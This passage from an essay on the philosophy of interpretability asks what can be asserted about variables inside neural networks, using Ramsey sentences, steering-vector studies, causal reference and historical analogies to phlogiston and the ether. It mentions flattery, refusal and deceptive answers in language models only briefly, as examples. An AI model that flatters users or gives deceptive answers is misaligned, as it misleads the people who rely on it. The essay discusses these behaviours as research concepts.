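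This threatens existence claims less than it may seem to. A linear probe that works on h also works on Qh once we adjust its weights, so the two networks carry the same linearly readable variables. The same reasoning applies to the belief-state experiments, because Shai and colleagues used linear regression to map activations to belief states, and the regression would have undone any Q. Their result shows that the belief geometry is present up to a linear map, but not that the network's own distances between activations match those between belief states. Q can still threaten claims about similarity, including the holist's claim that a word's meaning consists in its similarities to other words. If two networks behave identically but only one places "king" near "queen", the holist has to say either that the word means different things in the two networks or that the similarities that matter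 are not those between activations.

As with the Gaussian variables, further conditions reduce the freedom. Braun and colleagues prove that all solutions with the smallest possible sum of squared weights have the same similarity matrix, so their hidden activations differ only by a rotation or reflection. They obtain another unique matrix by minimising the hidden activations and the output weights instead. The two matrices can differ, so "the most economical solution" doesn't determine which inputs are similar until we specify what to minimise.

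Braun and colleagues also found that a network is forced into such a solution if it must be robust to noise in its weights, but not if it must be robust to noise in its inputs or do well on new examples. In their simulations, the same principles held for nonlinear networks. There may therefore be more reason to attribute definite similarities to a brain, whose connections are noisy, than to an artificial network whose weights stay fixed after training.

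## What can be asserted when the theory relating the variables is unknown?

The theorems about predictors and agents start from a precisely described task, and the tests for causal abstraction start from a proposed algorithm. For most of what a language model does, researchers have neither. For example, they may suspect that something in a model tracks whether the user is a child, but not know what sets it or which later layers read it. The claim is then hard even to write as a Ramsey sentence, because ∃x T(x, o) leaves open which things fill the roles, but T has to describe the roles.

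We could try leaving the theory open as well:

∃T ∃x T(x, o)

There are some variables, and there is some theory that correctly relates them to the network's inputs and outputs.

### The lookup table

This sentence is true of every deterministic network. Let x be a copy of the input, and let T be a table that lists the network's output for each value of x. For the same-or-different network, one entry would be "if x is A, B, C, C, the output is False". The network's input layer already holds x. The theory even passes intervention tests, since changing x changes the output exactly as the table predicts. But it is equally true whether the network follows the obvious procedure, counts matching pairs or has memorised its answers.

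Requiring T to describe the network's inner workings does not help. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that every network has what they call a straightforward explanation, a trace of its whole calculation on a given input. The trace amounts to a proof that this input produces this output. If x stands for all the activations and T for the equations of the layers, our sentence is true again, this time of variables the network actually uses.

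Researchers already have a complete and true theory of every network whose weights they can read, whereas geneticists in 1920 had no such theory of the cell. Network researchers lack a theory with few enough variables for a person to follow, but ∃T does not require one.

### Limits that exclude the table

One remedy is to limit how much x can hold. Suppose a device reads one pair of items, then a second, and can keep only a single yes-or-no value x in between. With four possible items, there are 16 first pairs and 16 second pairs, which makes 256 inputs and 2²⁵⁶ possible tasks, each assigning True or False to every input. There are 2¹⁶ ways to set x from the first pair and 2³² ways to set the output from x and the second pair, so the device can perform at most 2⁴⁸ of these tasks. The claim that one yes-or-no value is enough is therefore false for almost every task.

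This is true of the same-or-different task, where it also determines what x records. For any given second pair, the right answer if the first pair matched is the opposite of the right answer if it didn't. So x must differ between the two cases, and because it has only two values, it can't record anything else.

The limit has to apply to x before the end of the calculation. Otherwise x can be a copy of the output, which also has only two values, and "the output equals x" is true of every network that answers True or False. The actual same-or-different network receives its sixteen numbers all at once, so it doesn't have to reduce the first pair to one value before it processes the second.

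We can also require one variable to serve several tasks, but this works only if memory is limited, because a copy of the input could serve any number of tasks. If the device must also be able to report whether the first pair match, the same x is enough. If it must instead be able to report whether the first item was A, the device has to distinguish four kinds of first pair, which one yes-or-no value can't do. The claim that one value serves both tasks is therefore testable, since it is false for some pairs of tasks.

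The remaining limit is in predicting new cases. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) defines an explanation's accuracy as the probability it gives to the data researchers already had, and its fruitfulness as the probability it gives to data they collect later. A table of the network's outputs for the first 1,000 inputs tried has an accuracy of 1. If it treats True and False as equally likely for any other input, its fruitfulness on ten new inputs is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. The rule that compares the two matches scores 1 on both measures if the network follows it.

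A table listing the output for every possible input would also predict perfectly, and such a table exists even if nobody could write it down. To exclude it, we need to limit the theory's length. Ayonrinde and Jaburi measure conciseness by the number of bits needed to state an explanation, given some background knowledge. There are fewer than 2¹⁰¹ explanations of at most 100 bits, but 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences of 1,000 True-or-False outputs. If the outputs were fair coin tosses, the chance that any explanation this short would fit them all would be less than 1 in 2⁸⁹⁹. So "some theory of at most 100 bits yields these 1,000 outputs" is a strong claim, although it identifies neither the theory nor its variables. The background knowledge must be fixed beforehand, because even the table would be short to state in a language that had a one-word name for it.

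Counting the entities a theory posits would not work, since the table posits only x. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this measure parsimony and note its weakness, which is that it counts a very complex entity the same as a very simple one.

Another of their measures seems made for existence claims. Co-explanation is how much more probable an explanation makes the data as a whole than it would if each observation were independent:

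log [P(all the data) / (P(first observation) × P(second observation) × …)]

Suppose someone claims that a hidden setting, fixed at the start of each conversation, determines whether a model replies formally, but does not know how it is set. If both settings are equally likely, any one reply has a probability of 1/2 of being formal. Ten formal replies in a row also have a probability of 1/2, instead of the 1 in 1,024 they would have if the replies were independent. The ratio is 512, which is 9 bits of co-explanation. The claim predicts that the replies will agree, even though it does not predict any single reply. Agreement would not prove that there is such a setting, because a transformer receives its earlier replies as input and might imitate their style.

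### Two posits that failed

A claim that could be false may turn out to be false, as the claim that phlogiston exists did. Eighteenth-century chemists believed that everything that burns contains phlogiston, which escapes during burning. They thought metals lost it when they burned or rusted, and regained it from charcoal during smelting. Antoine Lavoisier argued instead that burning bodies take in a gas, which he named oxygen.

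The ether lasted longer. It was supposed to fill all of space and carry light as water carries waves. Siméon Poisson showed that Fresnel's wave theory implied a bright spot at the center of a small disc's shadow, a result he considered absurd. François Arago did the experiment and found the spot, even though the ether does not exist.

In 1981 Larry Laudan used cases such as phlogiston and the ether to argue that a theory's success is a poor reason to believe in what it posits. According to *Ramsey Sentence Realism as an Answer to the Pessimistic Meta-Induction* (2005), by Mark Newman (not the Newman who objected to Russell), the argument is that most theories once considered mature and successful were more or less false, so ours probably are too. If a way of asserting that something exists would have led careful people to believe in phlogiston or the ether, we should be wary of using it on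 a network.

### Asserting only what is known

The most cautious assertion leaves out the unknown part of the theory. Suppose the complete theory is K(x, o) and U(x, o), where K is known and U is not. Anything that fits both parts fits K, so ∃x K(x, o) follows from the complete theory and takes less evidence to establish. For the same-or-different network, K might be "the activation along some direction in the second layer is high when the first pair match and low when they do not, and changing it changes the output". How the later layers use this activation belongs to U.

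Philosophers of biology call an incomplete account of this kind a mechanism sketch. It shows some of the parts and their connections, with placeholders for steps nobody can yet describe. One placeholder here would be "some process turns this record and the last two items into an answer", which is a small ∃T that a lookup table would satisfy. A placeholder therefore adds almost nothing to the sketch's claims, which is harmless as long as nobody counts it as a finding. Carl Craver, a philosopher of neuroscience, has warned that words like "encode" and "represent" can hide such gaps by suggesting that we know what happens there.

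Ayonrinde and Jaburi require an explanation to give a continuous chain of causes from input to output, "without any unexplained gaps", so a sketch would not count as finished. That standard is sensible for explanations, but a claim that something exists can meet a lower one, as claims about genes did for decades.

It is hard to know what to leave out. Chemists in 1770 could have limited themselves to the claim that the same thing passes between a body and its surroundings when the body burns or rusts, and passes the other way in smelting. This is roughly true of oxygen. Most chemists also specified the direction, and got it wrong. Nobody would have considered the direction doubtful, since flames and smoke visibly leave a burning log. Omitting U does not protect us from errors in K, which is where these chemists would have put the direction.

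Researchers can test the two clauses of K separately, checking whether the direction tracks matches and whether it affects the answer. If both clauses hold for the same direction, researchers may assert that some state in the network records the match and influences the answer, at least for inputs like those tested. These tests don't show how the network calculates the answer, or whether other states also record the match.

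### Steering as manipulation

Entity realists take another approach. As Mark Newman describes them, they infer from a theory's success that its entities exist, but not that the theory is entirely true of them. Ian Hacking and Nancy Cartwright both defended versions of this view in 1983. Hacking's best-known example is an experiment in which physicists changed the electric charge on a tiny ball of niobium by spraying it with electrons or positrons. He thought that people who can use electrons as tools have every reason to believe in them, even if they hold conflicting theories of the electron. Cartwright argued that we may infer the most likely cause of an effect without believing the laws that are supposed to govern it.

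Steering a language model looks like a case of this. Researchers take pairs of texts of which one shows some behaviour, such as flattering the user, and the other does not. They record the activations for each, a₊ and a₋, and calculate the steering vector

v = average of (a₊ − a₋)

They then add λv, where λ sets the strength, to the activations during a new run. If the model flatters people more, one might conclude that v is its direction for flattery.

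*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin et al., 2024) tested this on 40 sets of questions, mostly with Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. Each question had two possible answers, one of which showed the behaviour. The paper measured how much the model's preference for that answer rose as λ went from −1.5 to 1.5. The effect varied greatly between questions for every behaviour. In several sets, adding v made the behaviour less likely on almost half the questions.

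Some of this variation had nothing to do with the behaviour. Tan and colleagues had randomised which answer was labelled A and which B, but steering still often worked better when the desired answer had a particular letter, or when it was "Yes" rather than "No". The favoured letter differed between sets, and for some sets these two factors explained a large part of the variation. There, v may not correspond to the intended concept. However, vectors that worked usually kept working, though less well, when the researchers changed the instructions in the prompt. The two models also tended to be steerable on the same sets, which would be surprising if the successes were flukes of one network.

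Units of sparse autoencoders can also steer a model. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* reports that amplifying a coffee unit in Llama 3.1 changed its continuation of "My favorite drink is" from cocktails to coffee. Steering worked best in the middle layers, tended to make the output chaotic in early layers, and had little effect in late ones. These are selected examples, so they show that steering can work but not how often.

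Even reliable steering would not single out one direction. Let s be the model's preference for the desired answer, and let g list how much s changes with a small change in each activation. For a small λ, adding λv changes s by about

λ(g · v)

where g · v is the sum of the products of their matching entries. Suppose g = (1, 0). The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, but both have g · v = 1 and so have the same effect. The formula also suggests how steering can backfire. g may differ between inputs, and wherever g · v is negative, adding v lowers s.

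In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), Joschka Braun used seven kinds of prompt to calculate steering vectors for the same behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat. Vectors from different kinds of prompt pointed in distinctly different directions, but they worked about equally well overall and tended to succeed or fail on the same behaviours.

Across 36 behaviours, steering was more reliable when the individual differences a₊ − a₋ pointed in similar directions, and when v separated the two kinds of text well. When the differences point in different directions, their average can be misleading. For example, if half are (2, 0) and half are (0, 2), the average is (1, 1), which matches neither. The model may then have two variables where the researchers expected one, and Tan and colleagues suggest this for some behaviours they could not steer.

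Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a straight direction poorly approximates the model's representation of the behaviour. This assumes that the model has one such representation. The results would also fit a model in which many unrelated states each contribute to the behaviour on some of the questions, and nothing represents the behaviour itself.

Successful steering is evidence that later layers respond to v in a way that affects this behaviour, on average and on inputs like those tested. It does not show that the network's activations move along v without intervention. Hacking's physicists sprayed electrons that already existed, whereas researchers calculate a steering vector and add it themselves. Interchange interventions are better evidence on this point because they use values that the network produced in another run.

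Manipulation would not have protected chemists from believing in phlogiston. In the 1780s Joseph Priestley heated burnt lead in hydrogen, which he called inflammable air. The gas disappeared and the lead became metallic again. Priestley thought he had put phlogiston back into the metal, but the hydrogen had removed oxygen from it. His method worked, and he was right that something real produced the effect, but he was wrong about what it was. The ether is less clear-cut. Hacking could say that nobody ever used it as a tool, but a physicist in 1890 might have replied that every radio transmitter shakes it. What counts as manipulating something depends partly on how we already describe it, so researchers who can turn a model's refusals on and off have better evidence that they are changing something than that the thing they are changing is a refusal variable.

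### Whatever produces this effect

In the 1970s Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued that a word can name something because of a causal connection to it, even if people's descriptions of it are badly wrong. People could name water by pointing at some long before anyone knew its chemistry. In the same way, it seems that a researcher might introduce the name R for "whatever in this model makes it refuse" without having any theory.

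It is also a very weak claim. If a deterministic network refuses a request, something in it caused the refusal, so R is bound to name something if we require only that it name a cause. Too many things meet that requirement: the words of the request, an early state that responds to dangerous topics, a later state that combines this with the user's apparent purpose, and a final state that makes "Sorry" the most likely next word. Philosophers call the question of which cause a name refers to the qua problem.

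We can narrow the choice by letting R be "the state in the middle layers whose removal stops refusals and leaves other answers unchanged". But this definition brings back a partial description of the state's role, so the causal approach still requires some theory. It also assumes there is only one such state. If requests about weapons and requests about medicines trigger separate states, R refers either to both together or to nothing definite.

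The same problem arises when we ask what a state or an output is about. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) apply Kripke's approach to the outputs of AI systems. They imagine a bank whose network, SmartCredit, gives a customer, Lucie, a score of 550 out of 1,000. The same initial program could have been trained on other data to assess political affiliation or favourite films. They therefore start from the idea that its outputs are about credit risk because of its causal history.

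But that history contains more than one candidate for what a score means. SmartCredit learned to reproduce scores that human assessors had given to earlier customers. Those scores depended on how risky the customers were, but presumably also on the assessors' habits and prejudices. "550" might therefore mean that Lucie is a bad risk, or that a human assessor would have called her one. We would have to say more about which causes matter before we could use the history to decide between the two.

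Experiments can sometimes determine which of two correlated properties activates a unit. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* discusses a unit with the automatic description "references to coffee". Texts about coffee usually contain the letters "coff", so either the topic or the letters could activate the unit. But it also activates on "coffin", and suppressing it in a sentence about a funeral made the model avoid "coffin" while still using words like "casket". The topic of coffee is therefore the wrong explanation, or at least an incomplete one. Similarly, a unit described as responding to hazards and influential experiences turned out to respond to the word "exposure", even when it referred to a photographer's exposure settings.

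On a purely causal approach, too many terms for failed posits refer to something real. If "phlogiston" meant whatever is responsible for burning, it would probably have named oxygen. But chemists already called oxygen "dephlogisticated air", meaning air without phlogiston, so oxygen would have been air without oxygen. Some philosophers have said that "ether" named the electromagnetic field, which is less absurd because the field does much of what the ether was supposed to do.

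Newman notes that many realists have adopted hybrid theories, on which a word names a cause only if the cause also fits some of the descriptions people associate with the word. For R, this means saying in advance which findings would make us withdraw the name. A researcher who has done so may assert that the model contains a state with that effect and those core features. This leaves open what the state represents and whether it has the same effect in other situations.

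### The no-miracles argument

The no-miracles argument starts from success in general, whereas the claims so far came from experiments on particular states. In science, the argument is that accurate new predictions would be a miracle if our theories were not at least approximately true, so we should believe that they are, and that the things they posit exist. Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply it to neural networks twice.

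The no-miracles argument for scientific realism can be applied to a trained network instead of a scientific theory. Networks make accurate predictions about data outside their training set, in tasks from classifying images to writing code. This would be a miracle if nothing inside them corresponded, even approximately, to things and regularities in the world. Trained networks that generalise well therefore contain representations of such things. If the argument works, it supports an existence claim without any theory of how the network operates.

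The second application is to researchers' explanations of the network. Suppose an explanation correctly predicts the activations at every layer, and those activations meet Harding's conditions for representation. It would be a remarkable coincidence if it were wrong about how the network works. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conclude that the explanation is probably close to what they call the ur-explanation, an idealised account of the network's behaviour in terms of the structures it has learned.

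In the first argument, the step from success to a particular representation is too quick. A network that judges whether two items are the same by comparing only their first numbers would be right on nearly every random input, including new ones. That shortcut would explain its success, even though the network would not represent whether the whole items are equal. Ayonrinde and Jaburi do allow that networks sometimes rely on memorised answers or faulty rules of thumb.

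A more general objection is that the argument ignores base rates. Suppose researchers test 1,000 explanations and only 10 are right. If 90% of the right ones and 5% of the wrong ones pass the test, then 9 right explanations pass along with about 50 wrong ones. An explanation that passes has only about a 15% chance of being right, even though it would be surprising for any given wrong explanation to pass. This matters for networks because a computer can generate thousands of candidate explanations.

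Ayonrinde and Jaburi refer to a version by Richard Dawid and Stephan Hartmann that avoids this mistake. Its main idea is that the overall rate of success is evidence about the base rate. Let h be the share of right explanations that pass, f the share of wrong ones that pass, s the share of all explanations that pass, and b the share that are right. Then s = hb + f(1 − b), so

b = (s − f) / (h − f)

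If h is 0.9 and f is 0.05 as before, but 20% of all the explanations pass, then b is about 0.18, and an explanation that passes has about a 79% chance of being right. Researchers can calculate this only if they count the explanations that fail as well as those that pass. They also need to know f, which the triviality results suggest could be high. If alignment maps can be arbitrarily complicated, every algorithm for the task passes, so f and h are both 1 and passing is no evidence that an explanation is right.

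The dispute over networks for group operations suggests that f is not negligible in practice. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that the first two explanations appeared valid but contradicted each other, so at least one was wrong. This also casts some doubt on their claim that each network has a unique ur-explanation, although the network may have one that neither team had found. They concede that the statistical tests people use may be much too weak to show that an explanation is faithful.

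*The probabilistic no miracles argument* (Sprenger, 2015) argues that how strong the no miracles argument is depends on the discipline and on how stable its theories are. By that standard, the argument gives fairly weak support to explanations of how networks work, since researchers kept revising their account of even the small group-operation networks. It may give stronger support to the modest conclusion that successful networks contain something that corresponds to the world.

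*Explaining AI's successes* (2026) argues that predictive success, such as that of the AI weather forecaster GraphCast, is evidence of hidden quasi-representations, which would be representations if they were also about something. This conclusion is modest because one can accept it without deciding whether anything in GraphCast is about air pressure. The paper also defends the argument against the charge that it is trivial. A lookup table is a useful test of any such defence, because a complete table of past and future weather would also predict perfectly. If the table's entries count as quasi-representations, almost anything inside the network could satisfy the conclusion.

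### What survives when a theory fails

The bright spot in the shadow was the kind of new prediction that the no-miracles argument relies on, so the argument would have led us to believe in the ether. Realists have answered by believing less of a successful theory. Worrall recommends believing its equations, which in Fresnel's case survived intact. In other cases, the old equations survive only as approximations under special conditions. Worrall thinks Fresnel succeeded because he was right that light depends on something that oscillates at right angles to its path, whatever that something is.

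Worrall's answer works well for the ether but doesn't help with phlogiston, for which chemists had no equations. Mark Newman objects more generally that the answer covers only the mathematical sciences. He also repeats Stathis Psillos's argument that no predictions follow from equations alone, so a theory's predictive success cannot be a reason to believe only its equations.

The restriction to mathematics matters less for networks, where every quantity is a number. Othello-GPT is a small example of Worrall's point. When researchers switched from describing pieces by colour to describing them as "mine" and "yours", the earlier colour probes were still as accurate. A researcher who had believed only in the measured relation between activations and board positions would have had nothing to retract.

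Pierre Cruse and David Papineau give a different answer, which Newman presents as an improvement on Worrall's. They recommend believing that a successful theory's Ramsey sentence is approximately true. The ether theory's Ramsey sentence can be approximately true even if "ether" names nothing, as long as something comes close to filling the ether's role, as the electromagnetic field arguably does. Their answer also applies to theories without equations.

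Phlogiston is a harder case. Oxygen fits its role, except that burning things absorb oxygen and were supposed to release phlogiston. Metals do lose electrons when they burn and regain them in smelting, as they were supposed to lose and regain phlogiston, but electrons are not found only in combustible things. If we accept either as a close enough fit, the phlogiston theory's Ramsey sentence is approximately true and chemists were wrong about less than we thought; otherwise it is false. Cruse and Papineau avoid having to decide what "phlogiston" names, but they still have to decide how closely something must fit the role.

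Like Lewis, Cruse and Papineau keep all the older terms in the Ramsey sentence. Newman's main objection is to ask how we can tell which of these terms are legitimate. A later theory could have adopted "caloric", the supposed fluid of heat, as an established term, and its Ramsey sentence would then have depended on something that does not exist. Terms can also change their meaning between theories, as "mass" arguably did between Newtonian and relativistic physics. Newman concludes that Cruse and Papineau still rely on the older terms to refer, so their view may be ordinary scientific realism.

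For networks, the force of this objection depends on which words a claim keeps. "Layer", "activation" and "output" have exact definitions that do not depend on any theory of what the network is doing, so a claim about how they are related can still hold if researchers change their minds about the algorithm. "Feature" is less safe because its meaning varies between papers. "Belief" and "deception" are riskier still. A claim that some state causes deceptive answers may be false even if the state exists and has the measured effects, because the answers may not be deceptive.
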